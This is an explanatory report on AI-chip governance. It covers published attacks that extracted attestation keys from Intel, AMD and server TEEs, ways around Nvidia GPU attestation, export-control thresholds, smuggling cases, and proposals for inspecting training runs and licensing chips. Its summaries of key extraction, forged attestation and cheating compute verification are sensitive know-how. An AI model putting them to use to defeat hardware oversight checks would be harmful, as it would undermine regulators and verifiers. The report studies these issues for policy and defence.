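Gu and colleagues tested how well the H100's confidential mode protects the GPU from its host. The mode blanked almost all of the control registers that the host can normally read, but 1,042 fields, or 0.02 per cent, still showed values whose meaning Nvidia has not published. Commands to the GPU were encrypted, but information about their order was not, so a malicious operator could watch the sequence and perhaps repeat or drop some commands. These leaks, which the team reported to Nvidia, are far less serious than the loss of a key. The team could not assess several parts of the system because the code is closed.

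### Keys that got out

In August 2018, before GPUs had attestation keys, academics published Foreshadow, an attack that extracted these keys from Intel processors with SGX. It needed only software running on the target machine. Intel fixed the flaw by updating its microcode, the processor's internal software, and gave updated machines new keys. Jo Van Bulck and Daniel Genkin, who both worked on Foreshadow, later worked on separate physical attacks that became public in the autumn of 2025.

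Those attacks exploited a trade-off in server chips. The PC version of SGX protected its memory against tampering and replay, but covered only 512 megabytes. To cover up to a terabyte on servers, Intel dropped those guarantees, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that in the server version, the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted text, whereas on PCs the result changed with every write. Someone who can watch the memory can therefore see patterns without the encryption key.

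Battering RAM, an attack published in September 2025 by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. KU Leuven put the cost at under €50. The team extracted the SGX key on which Intel's attestation depends and, on AMD's SEV-SNP, forged attestation reports and implanted lasting backdoors in protected virtual machines (De Meulemeester, 2026). The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack affected systems with DDR4 memory, an older standard. The attacker needed only limited access to the motherboard, such as a maintenance worker might have, and left no trace.

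Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap at about the same time. Using second-hand equipment worth less than $1,000, they extracted an SGX attestation key from a fully updated server within 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. They used such keys to decrypt data meant to be private on two blockchain networks, Phala and Secret, and to fake proofs of storage on a third, Crust.

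According to Intel, both attacks applied to its third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory. In October 2025 the WireTap team (Chuang and colleagues) showed with TEE.fail that newer machines with DDR5 were also vulnerable. The equipment again cost them under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier estimates. The keys they extracted let them sign any SGX or TDX report. On AMD's Zen 5 processors they recovered signing keys belonging to a program inside a protected virtual machine. This was a serious breach, but they did not obtain AMD's attestation key.

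They also defeated Nvidia's attestation without breaking into an Nvidia GPU. With a forged TDX report, they could present a report from a GPU in another computer as if it came from a GPU in their own. They then ran AI workloads without protection while passing Nvidia's check. The GPU's signature was genuine, but the verifier relied on the main processor to establish which machine the GPU was in.

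Intel and AMD did not dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 as affected and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that no microcode update could change how its existing processors encrypt memory. After WireTap and Battering RAM, it had already declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, and had pointed to a 2021 paper that disclosed the limits of its memory encryption. It added that an integrity feature in newer Xeons gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because it also considers physical attacks out of scope.

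### The attacks of 2026

Most of the attacks published in 2026 needed no physical access. They assumed a malicious operator, the adversary that these products are supposed to exclude. Makers treated several of these attacks as faults to repair.

In January, researchers at the CISPA institute in Germany disclosed StackWarp, which affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. An attacker with control of the host could run code inside a protected virtual machine and, according to CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026), did not need to read the machine's memory to do so. AMD rated the flaw as low severity and told SecurityWeek that patches for its server processors had been available since July 2025. Tom's Hardware reported that Fabricked, another software attack on SEV-SNP, let a malicious host read protected memory and forge attestation reports.

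TDXRay, an attack on Intel's TDX, gathers information about a protected virtual machine from side effects of its activity, again using only software. In November 2025, its discoverers warned Intel, and also warned Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI because those six companies publicly rely on confidential computing to run AI models privately.

In May, Shen and Qin extracted the root secret from which an AMD EPYC Milan processor derives its attestation keys. They could then forge reports for any version of its firmware. The attack required control of the host and the ability to install old firmware, but no special equipment. AMD acknowledged the first of the two flaws behind the attack and issued a security brief.

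The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* covers two later disclosures. DDRop, disclosed in September, used a circuit board costing under $200 to break the memory protection of TDX, server SGX and SEV-SNP. Like earlier physical attacks, it required access to the machine, though only briefly, and the attacker also had to control the machine's software. Mior and Skyfall, disclosed in November, were software attacks on SEV-SNP that let a malicious host read protected data. Mior could also alter a virtual machine's memory and fake its attestation report. AMD had firmware and microcode fixes dated 12 August, but customers had to wait for server makers to deliver them, and AMD's own schedule ran to December.

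### When the suspect has the machine

Intel and AMD can fairly say that they never promised protection against the physical attacks. They designed confidential computing for data centres where the cloud company guards the building, and they relied on those guards to prevent physical tampering. Nvidia's threat model is somewhat stricter. Gu and colleagues describe an attacker who may tamper with the connection to the GPU or remove the GPU from the server, but not one who opens the chip's package to probe the wiring inside. The model also doesn't cover an operator who switches the GPU off.

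Chuang and colleagues found customers who had overlooked this limit, including some blockchain networks that admit any machine that passes attestation so that nobody has to trust its owner. A verifier enforcing export controls would be in the same position, since the party under suspicion would keep the chip in its own building for years.

The proposed remedies do not transfer well to export controls either. *TEE Anchor* recommends that, until better hardware arrives, customers verify which organisation manages a machine, since an attacker must get into the building to attach a circuit board. Intel suggests that platform owners show which machines they control, and Chuang and colleagues report that some networks have begun to check for a secure cloud location or accept only listed processors. This advice is sensible for a hospital choosing between cloud companies but circular for an export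 official. The official wants the attestation report to help establish where a chip is and who has it, but the report is reliable only if the official already knows this.

None of the physical attacks of 2025 and 2026 extracted Nvidia's fused key, so they do not show that anyone with $1,000 can copy the key of an H100. They targeted memory modules that plug into the motherboard, whereas a data-centre GPU has its memory inside the same package as the processor. Gu and colleagues judge that probing that memory would be difficult and likely to destroy the chip. A licensing office that only wanted to confirm a GPU's identity could ask for the GPU's report alone, without relying on a TDX or SEV report.

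The absence of a published attack is some evidence that the key is hard to reach, but it is weaker than it seems, because academic groups seldom have expensive GPUs to ruin and have little reason to try. A smuggler with a thousand GPUs could sacrifice a few, and a state laboratory could sacrifice more.

### What one stolen key is worth

The damage from a stolen key depends on how many machines it can speak for and on what the verifier is willing to accept.

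| Stolen secret | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|
| SGX attestation key of 2018 | Pose as any machine in a large group, because the signatures were anonymous |
| Intel key from TEE.fail, where the verifier accepts any genuine Intel processor | Pass off any computer as a protected one |
| The same key, where the verifier accepts only listed processors | Pose as one listed processor, if the stolen key belongs to it |
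| Root secret of an AMD Milan processor | Sign for that processor at any firmware version |
| Master key of the Secret network, which all its validators share | Decrypt the contracts of the whole network |
| Fused key of an Nvidia GPU (no published theft) | Pose as that GPU |

The 2018 case shows how privacy protections can help an attacker. SGX used a descendant of Direct Anonymous Attestation, so reports signed with one stolen key could not be distinguished from those of honest machines. Nvidia's GPUs each attest under their own identity, so an owner who wants to forge reports for two hundred diverted GPUs needs two hundred keys, provided that the licensing office keeps a list of the GPUs and requests a report from each one. If the office accepts a report from any genuine H100, the owner needs only one key.

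AMD designed SEV-SNP so that updates can also limit the damage. Each processor starts from a root secret and hashes it repeatedly, more times for older firmware, so that every version gets a different key. In the toy hash from earlier, with the second number set to zero, suppose version 3 uses the root secret 123 as its key. Multiplying by 7 and squaring gives 741,321, so version 2 gets the last three digits, 321. Repeating the step gives 5,049,009, so version 1 gets 009. A thief who breaks into version 2 learns 321 and can work out 009, but with a secure hash he cannot feasibly recover 123. AMD can then repair the flaw, release version 3 and tell verifiers to reject anything older.

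Shen and Qin obtained a secret that lets an attacker compute a processor's key for every firmware version, so new firmware cannot restore trust in that processor. Intel could recover from Foreshadow by fixing the vulnerability and issuing new keys. The same remedy would not work against TEE.fail, because an owner could extract the new key from the same machine with the same equipment.

The remaining remedy is revocation. Nvidia's verifier already checks whether a GPU's certificate is still valid, and Nvidia could revoke the certificate of any chip whose key it knew to be stolen. But it would first have to learn of the theft, and smugglers, unlike researchers, do not report theirs to the maker. A verifier might notice if the same GPU appeared to be attesting from two places, but not if the owner used the stolen key only to attest for the GPU it came from. If a flaw affected a whole product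 line, revoking every certificate would also cut off honest customers. A GPU with a revoked certificate can still compute unless a driver or licence check stops it.

A tamper-evident seal on the processor would not have recorded the 2025 attacks, because the researchers worked on the memory slots beside it. The seal would have to enclose the whole server, and ordinary repairs would then break it too. Someone would also have to inspect it in a building that belongs to the party suspected of tampering. Tamper-resistant packaging could make a key harder to reach, and proposals for a guarantee processor, a security module that would enforce rules on an AI chip, include a tamper-resistant enclosure.

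## From October 2022: chip export controls and smuggling

Before autumn 2022, Nvidia could sell its best data-centre chips to most commercial customers in China without a licence, so the US government had little reason to ask where the chips were. In late August the government sent Nvidia and AMD notices restricting some of those sales, according to Wilson Sonsini's client note *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls*. On 7 October BIS replaced the notices with a general rule.

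### The rule of October 2022

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that China was using supercomputers and AI to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. It also said that China's policy of merging civilian and military research made it hard to tell what a product was for. BIS therefore restricted chips by performance and destination. Exporters needed a licence to send them to China, even to a civilian buyer, and BIS would presume against granting one. The rule also covered chips made abroad with certain US technology, which mattered because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan.

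Under 3A090, the new entry on the control list, a chip needed a licence only if it met two criteria. Its links to other chips (apart from ordinary memory) had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second in total, and its performance score had to reach 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each. BIS gave the example of a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second (300 × 16 = 4,800). Link speed matters because developers split the training of a large model among thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results.

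Nvidia soon had chips that met only one of the tests. It began offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with slower links, in late 2022, and the H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in 2023.

### One chip against two rules

By Nvidia's specifications, the A800 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is above the threshold. Its fast links carry 400 gigabytes a second and its ordinary connection to the main processor adds 64, for a total of 464, which is below the 600 threshold. In 2022 a Chinese company could therefore buy it without a licence. The A100 has the same score, but its links carry a total of 664 gigabytes a second, so selling it to a Chinese company required a licence.

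The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap a year later. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some uncontrolled chips had proved nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones. The revised thresholds do not test link speed, although BIS wrote in reply to one comment that it was keeping the parameter. A score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls, so the A800 needed a licence from November 2023.

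Without a further test, Nvidia could have stayed below the 4,800 threshold by selling half-size A800s, each scoring 2,496, and buyers could have ordered twice as many. BIS therefore added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. An A800 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 / 826, or about 6.0. A half-size A800 would have the same density because its score and area would both be halved. The 2023 rule puts any data-centre chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 in the strictest tier.

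| Chip | Score | Fast links (GB/s) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| Half an A800 (imaginary) | 2,496 | 200 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |

The 2023 rule also had a lower tier, for which exporters to China could notify BIS and wait 25 days for an objection instead of applying for a licence. For low-density chips, that tier began at a score of 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a threshold, she would control the new one the next day, but the H20 did not need a licence until April 2025.

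BIS had read reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. The revision also extended the licence requirement to more than forty countries, with a presumption of approval for most buyers in those not under a US arms embargo. It required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in China. Exporters now had to know who ultimately owned their customers, and a chip cannot provide that information.

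### The safeguard that BIS asked about

In 2023, BIS asked for comment on technical safeguards, inviting proposals for hardware that would stop controlled chips from working together in numbers large enough to train the most capable models. BIS could exempt chips with such a safeguard from the controls. It also asked what the safeguard would cost, how long it would take to bring to market and whether anyone would buy it.

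The example in the rule is a sealed group of up to 256 AI chips with their main processors and network cards. Data would move at full speed inside the group, but traffic between the group and the outside could not exceed one gigabyte a second in at least one direction. Each device would present a cryptographic signature to the others, using a private key in a "tamperproof silicon root-of-trust". The neighbouring devices would act as verifiers, and the distrusted party would be the owner, who might try to wire several groups together.

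BIS may have picked those numbers because they would make it slow to train a very large model. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 256 H100s would need about 31 years to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training above which a US executive order of the same month required developers to report. To finish sooner, an owner would have to connect many such groups. But groups that train one model have to exchange updates, and for a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, an update is 2,000 gigabytes. Sending it would take 33 minutes at one gigabyte a second, compared with a few seconds over an H100's own links. However, some training methods exchange updates rarely, and if the groups did so only once a day, a 33-minute transfer would add little delay.

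The official record from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) lists 41 comments on the whole rule by the deadline of 18 January 2024. BIS had asked for a limit on how chips are combined, not a way to locate them. A sealed group of 256 chips would have worked equally well in a country to which their export was banned.

### The Diffusion rule, January to May 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to almost any country and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy the chips with few restrictions, while countries under a US arms embargo still could not buy them. The rule capped every other country's imports through 2027 at a total score of 790 million, or roughly 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 each. Approved data-centre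 companies could get more by accepting security and reporting conditions.

The rule had an exception for small orders. Each year, a company could receive chips with a total score of up to 26.9 million, or about 1,700 H100s, without drawing on its country's allowance. The exception would have spared universities and small firms much paperwork, but a smuggler could also have used it to order about 17,000 H100s by registering ten companies.

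BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule, so the caps were never tested. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that the Trump administration had not announced a replacement, and that the president had spent the week in the Middle East announcing deals to send AI chips there. The 2023 list of countries requiring a licence therefore still applied. Malaysia was not on it, so an exporter could ship H100s to a Malaysian-owned company there without a licence, and BIS had no application to examine.

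### Estimates of the traffic

Erich Grunewald, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also used Malaysia as his example in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In that example, a shell company or distributor imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them on to China, and the shell company disappears. Grunewald said shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

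Grunewald and Tim Fist had produced the most quoted estimate of the trade, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published in June 2025. Their median estimate was that 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The two inferred the total from reported cases and other indirect evidence, because smuggled chips can't be counted directly. If single shipments can contain 10,000 chips, fourteen would account for the whole median, so the result depends heavily on how many such shipments went unnoticed. The estimate is good evidence that smuggling was more than a minor problem, but it is too uncertain to show whether smuggling rose or fell from one year to the next.

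Transformer cites a *New York Times* report of vendors openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen, and a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China within three months. If each chip, with its share of the server, cost $50,000, that would be 20,000 chips in a quarter, or 80,000 a year at that rate. This estimate is well inside the CNAS range, although the price is an assumption and the investigation covered 2025 rather than 2024.

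### Charges and guilty pleas

Court cases provide firmer evidence, but of much smaller quantities. In Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department, they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. That is perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 chips, a few per cent of the CNAS median estimate. Prosecutors charged two other men in the same investigation and alleged that workers in US warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

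In the largest case, still unproven, federal prosecutors in New York in March 2026 charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, with conspiring to divert servers to China. They did not charge the company. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and at least $510 million worth of those went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. The indictment also alleges that the conspirators set out thousands of dummy servers in a warehouse for the manufacturer's auditors to count.

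*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), an opinion piece by a former Heritage Foundation analyst, treats $2.5 billion as money made from smuggled chips and uses it to rebut Nvidia. This goes further than the indictment, where the figure is the value of all sales to the intermediary. Singapore authorities have also charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips bound for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, but a charge of lying to a supplier does not establish where the chips ended up.

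Several news organisations had already published evidence of diversion when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a visit to Taiwan in 2025, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." His statement was therefore wrong, although no US court had yet convicted anyone in the cases described here. Huang pointed out that Nvidia's newest system weighed nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack, but the smugglers used freight companies, and the H100s in these cases came in much smaller servers.

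In December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that computers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything and blamed a complicated supply chain, in which the chips reached China through "our customers' customers' customer". Nvidia sells mostly to server makers and distributors, so it is plausible that it often doesn't know who ends up with a chip. But it is less plausible that it had no grounds for suspicion, because Huang testified that one buyer, Megaspeed, had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments. Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

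### Paperwork, visits and hidden trackers

BIS had few people to investigate further. Its 2024 budget of about $191 million had to cover every product it controls, from machine tools to aircraft parts. A single export control officer, the official who visits foreign buyers, was responsible for Southeast Asia and Australasia. Much of the work therefore fell to exporters, who had to look for warning signs in their own orders. The 2023 rule added five such signs, mostly for companies that make chips or supply chip factories. BIS also expected the new notification procedure to bring in 3,000 filings a year, each of which its staff would have to read within 25 days.

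A visit can confirm whether a server is in the building, if the host government allows it. Under a policy that BIS adopted on the same day as the 2022 rule, if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS could begin placing the company on a list of unverified buyers. After another 60 days, it could begin moving the company to the Entity List, which bars most US exports to it. This gave the buyer's government a reason to cooperate, but it had no effect on a shell company that had already closed, and the four-month process left ample time to move a small shipment of servers elsewhere.

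The dummy servers in the Super Micro indictment suggest how inspection visits can fail even when the inspector gets in. An auditor who walks through a warehouse counts boxes and reads labels, and if the allegations are true, the people under inspection had supplied both the boxes and the labels.

Reuters reported in August 2025, citing people with direct knowledge, that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought likely to be diverted. The shipments included Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips. In one 2024 case, investigators put large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves. US agents have used trackers on other controlled goods for decades, and here they used them to build cases against particular smugglers.

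A tracker works only until someone finds it. Smugglers knew about the trackers, and in one US case prosecutors quoted a message telling an associate to search a shipment of servers carefully. Trackers also have to be installed by hand, so they are limited to shipments that someone already suspects. Because a tracker is attached to a box or server, a smuggler can remove the chips and leave it behind. An attestation key is in every chip and is hard to remove, but the chip's owner knows about it and can block attestation requests.

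### Which routes a location check would reveal

A location check would work best in Grunewald's typical case, in which a Malaysian company resells its chips to China. If the new owner lets the chips answer a challenge, the reply can show that they are not in Malaysia. Otherwise, the verifier gets no reply. Relabeling the chips would not help the owner, because the key is in the silicon. Dummy servers would also fail, because they contain no chip that could sign a nonce.

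This assumes that someone has recorded which keys went to which buyer. If a chip passes through a server maker, two distributors and a shell company, it could become impossible to trace to a named buyer, even though Nvidia can still tell that it is genuine. The licensing office would then know that a particular H100 had stopped responding, but not whom to contact about it.

A location check cannot detect rented access, because it will correctly show that chips are in Malaysia even while a developer in Shanghai uses them. BIS raised the problem in 2023, when it asked cloud companies whether they could tell that a customer was training a model with dangerous capabilities, but its rule on remote access came only in November 2026. The check also cannot detect a violation when a Chinese company's subsidiary buys chips abroad and keeps them there, because the chips are at the declared address and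 the violation depends on who owns the subsidiary.

When a chip does not respond, it may have been smuggled or may not have been installed yet. Huang told the Senate that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before a data centre sets them up. Suppose a Malaysian company receives 1,000 chips in 125 servers and secretly sends ten of the servers to China. After a month, 85 servers respond from Malaysia and 40 do not. Thirty of those 40 are waiting to be installed, but the office cannot distinguish them from the ten that were smuggled. After three months, the 30 have been installed and respond too, so only the smuggled servers are still not responding.

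This would still be a great improvement for an agency with one officer in the region, because she could go to one warehouse and ask to see ten specific servers. She would have to check that they responded while she was there, or the company could show her dummies. But if the servers had been smuggled to China, they could have been running there for up to three months by then, on a network cut off from the outside if the new owner was careful. A shorter deadline would reduce that time, but it would also send her to more companies that had missed the deadline only because their racks arrived late.

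## 2020 to 2025: proposals to govern AI through its chips

A chip can stay at its declared address and still be used to train a model that its owner has promised not to train. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, published by Miles Brundage of OpenAI and dozens of co-authors in April 2020, before the export controls, considered promises of this kind. It called for AI companies to make claims that outsiders could check, such as how they protected users' data or how much computing power they had put into a project. One of its recommendations was that industry and universities develop security features for AI chips, which had no established equivalent of the enclaves in ordinary processors. The recommendations were mostly meant for developers that wanted to show their claims were true. Later designers planned for less willing owners, and some proposed chips that would stop working without permission.

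### Snapshots and transcripts

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit assumed that a developer would break a rule on training if it could still appear to comply. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind described in 2022.) The rule might cap the computing power used to train one model, or forbid training on code for breaking into computers. A government or an international body would verify compliance.

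A neural network consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts in many small steps. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a piece. Shavit's firmware would pause the chip at random moments, on average once every ten days in his worked example, and copy that piece to the developer's own storage. The timing is random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each copy. The firmware would hash the copy and either keep the hash on the chip or sign it and send it to a server that the verifier trusts. The hash does not reveal the weights, but it would expose a developer who later presented different ones, because their hash would not match.

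A snapshot shows which numbers were in the chip, but not how they got there. The developer therefore keeps a transcript of each training run, which contains the settings, the data in the order the model received them, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. For every snapshot that an inspector finds, the developer must supply a transcript that leads to it. Re-running the whole transcript would take as much computation as the original training, so inspectors re-run samples. They train from one checkpoint on the listed data and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The match can only be approximate, because small hardware effects make even identical runs diverge.

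Suppose a transcript has 1,000 such segments and the developer has invented 100 of them. Re-running 20 segments takes 2 per cent of the original computing power. The chance that at least one of the 20 is invented is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent.

This assumes that an invented segment fails when someone re-runs it. Shavit borrowed the test from work on proving who owns a model, and other researchers had already found ways to fool the original version. A developer trying to fool Shavit's version is also better equipped than the cheats in that earlier work, because it has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to use more computing power on a forgery than it used to train the model. Shavit left a provably secure test as an open problem and suggested partial defences. If the starting weights must come from a short seed fed into a known random-number generator, a developer cannot present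 one long run as several short ones. If the chips log a hash of the settings and data before training begins, the developer cannot compose a false transcript afterwards to fit the snapshot. But logging the data in advance doesn't suit reinforcement learning, in which much of the training data comes from the model's own attempts at a task. Developers have come to rely on that method far more since 2023.

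Developers would not want to hand over their data and weights for these checks, so they would at first submit only hashes of the transcript. They would then load the real transcript onto a separate cluster of chips that both sides trusted and that was cut off from outside networks. The checks would run there, and the inspectors would see only the results.

### How many chips to inspect

Shavit did not think remote attestation was enough against a determined government that physically held the chips. He expected most attacks on the hardware to leave physical damage. An inspector would therefore examine a random sample of chips, in the data centre or at a neutral site. The inspector would check each chip's serial number, collect the hashes and look for signs of tampering.

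If a fraction *p* of a developer's chips took part in a hidden run, a chip chosen at random has a probability of 1 − *p* of being uninvolved. The probability that *n* random choices all miss the run is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one involved chip is

**1 − (1 − *p*)^*n***

| Share of chips in the hidden run | Inspections for a 90% chance | Inspections for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
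| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |

The number of inspections needed depends on the share of a developer's chips used in the run, regardless of how many it owns. Small runs inside large fleets therefore require the most inspections. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s secretly uses 314 of them for a year, which at full speed amounts to about 10^25 operations. The formula gives 733 inspections for a 90 per cent chance of detection. But some of the 314 chips will have no snapshot to find, because with one taken every ten days on average, a chip has a 5 per cent chance of going a month without one. Allowing for this, Shavit arrives at 771 inspections a year. Detecting a run thirteen times larger would take 60, while detecting one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take about 24,300.

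A developer hiding a training run gains almost nothing by using fewer chips for longer. Suppose inspectors open 60 of the 100,000 chips each quarter. If the run uses 1,000 chips for one quarter, the probability of finding it is 1 − 0.99^60, or 45.3 per cent. If it uses 250 chips for a year, inspectors open 240 chips in that time, and the probability is 1 − 0.9975^240, or 45.2 per cent. Splitting a run among several companies works better, because each company uses a smaller share of its own chips. Shavit therefore proposed sampling all companies' chips as if they belonged to one company. He estimated that catching a run of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world, among ten million chips each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did a thousand a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy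 Agency employed in 2021.

Shavit calculated these odds only for runs of at least twice the limit. A snapshot from before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. A verifier that wanted these odds for runs of 10^25 operations would have to set the limit at half that number.

### What the scheme takes for granted

The fraction *p* refers to chips known to the verifier. Shavit wanted governments to keep a directory of who owned each chip, starting at the factory, where counting is easiest. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make suitable chips. But hundreds of thousands of chips had already left those plants, many without the necessary security features. Smuggled chips would also be missing from the directory or listed under a company that no longer had them. Random inspections of listed chips would not detect a run on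 unlisted ones.

The scheme also depends on dangerous models needing large training runs on data-centre chips. It does not cover small models, and it cannot prevent people from copying a large model once it exists. The firmware cannot reliably distinguish training from a climate simulation, so some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would therefore cover only the chips that the developer has agreed to have monitored, which is a serious gap if the developer can choose which ones. The verifier also has to trust the chip maker, which signs the firmware and could include a way to switch off the logging.

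None of these assumptions is absurd, but the scheme needs all of them, and a transcript test that nobody had yet made secure. Shavit presented the scheme as a list of problems to solve. Its most useful result is the sampling arithmetic, which shows that inspectors can police very large training runs without watching every chip.

### Licences that run out

Shavit's inspectors can expose a violation, but the developer can go on using the chips. In January 2024 two US research institutes proposed chips that need periodic permission to run. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, described a security module for every high-end data-centre chip. The module would block the chip if its firmware was not genuine and current, or if it lacked a valid operating licence where the rules required one. RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel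 Kulp and six colleagues, in the same month. Its subtitle refers to exempting chips from 3A090, the control-list entry for which BIS had requested technical safeguards.

CNAS argued that much of the technology was already in wide use. Apple uses it to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and many online games use the TPM to stop cheating. But CNAS conceded that commercial versions are not usually designed to resist a well-funded attacker who has the hardware, and estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden them. The physical attacks on server processors in 2025 suggest that this work was necessary.

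Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out the simplest licensing scheme that a manufacturer might deliver as a firmware update, even to chips it had already sold. The scheme is called offline licensing because the chip needs no permanent network link. An owner can email the regulator a list of chip numbers and load the licences by hand.

Each licence is a small file that contains one chip's number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The regulator signs the file with its private key. The matching public key is in the chip's firmware, which the manufacturer has signed, so the owner cannot replace the key. When the chip starts, it checks for a valid licence and does no computing without one.

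| Licence the owner loads | Result |
|---|---|
| No. 8 for chip 451, 10^15 cycles | Accepted; the chip records that it has used no. 8 |
| No. 8 again | Rejected, because the number must be higher than 8 |
| No. 9 for chip 452 | Rejected, because it is for another chip |
| No. 9 for chip 451, with the allowance changed to 10^18 | Rejected, because the signature no longer matches |
| No. 9 for chip 451, unchanged | Accepted |

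A counter then falls with every clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for the next licence. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, 10^15 cycles last just under seven days. In this basic design, the owner loses any remaining allowance when the power goes off.

The licence covers a set amount of use, so it has no expiry date. A company that received a new licence every week but ran its chips only every other week would have 26 spare licences after a year. If the regulator then stopped issuing licences, the company could keep running its chips for another six months. Petrie suggests that before issuing more licences, regulators ask for an attestation report showing that the chip has used its old ones. An expiry date would require a clock that the owner could not turn back or stop by cutting the power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara,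 Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a survey based on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, discusses clocks and secure power sources among other components.

The record of used licences must be kept in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie's preferred option is a set of microscopic fuses, which a chip can blow but not restore. He thought an existing chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. A chip with 100 fuses and weekly licences would run out in less than two years. Monthly licences would make the fuses last eight years, but a smuggler would have up to a month of computing after the last licence. If a chip has no suitable memory, it can send the regulator a random number each time it starts and wait for a signed reply. This reverses the usual roles in attestation, since the chip issues the challenge and the regulator answers it.

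In April 2024 Petrie guessed that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. He inferred from an Nvidia product brief that the H100 already had the essential features, though he could not tell how much secure memory it had left. He cited as a precedent the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia had put into some gaming cards in 2021. The precedent was awkward because Nvidia soon released a driver that removed the limit by mistake, and had to reinstate it.

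### One flaw, many chips

A mistake like that would be worse in a licensing scheme. Chips can block older firmware, but they accept any newer version that the manufacturer has signed. If one release has an exploitable flaw, an owner who stops updating at that release can use the flaw for as long as the chip lasts.

Rohlf (2024), a critic of the CNAS and RAND proposals, argued that designers should care most about how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. If finding a software flaw costs $2 million and the flaw unlocks every chip of that type, a smuggler with 20,000 chips pays $100 per chip. If the smuggler instead has to extract a separate key from each chip at $10,000 apiece, the total is $200 million. Petrie had also ranked attacks that scale cheaply first among the dangers he listed. Rohlf doubted that comparisons with the iPhone were reassuring, because a government that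 wants to train AI models would spend far more on defeating the chips' protections than people who want to install unapproved apps would spend on defeating a phone's.

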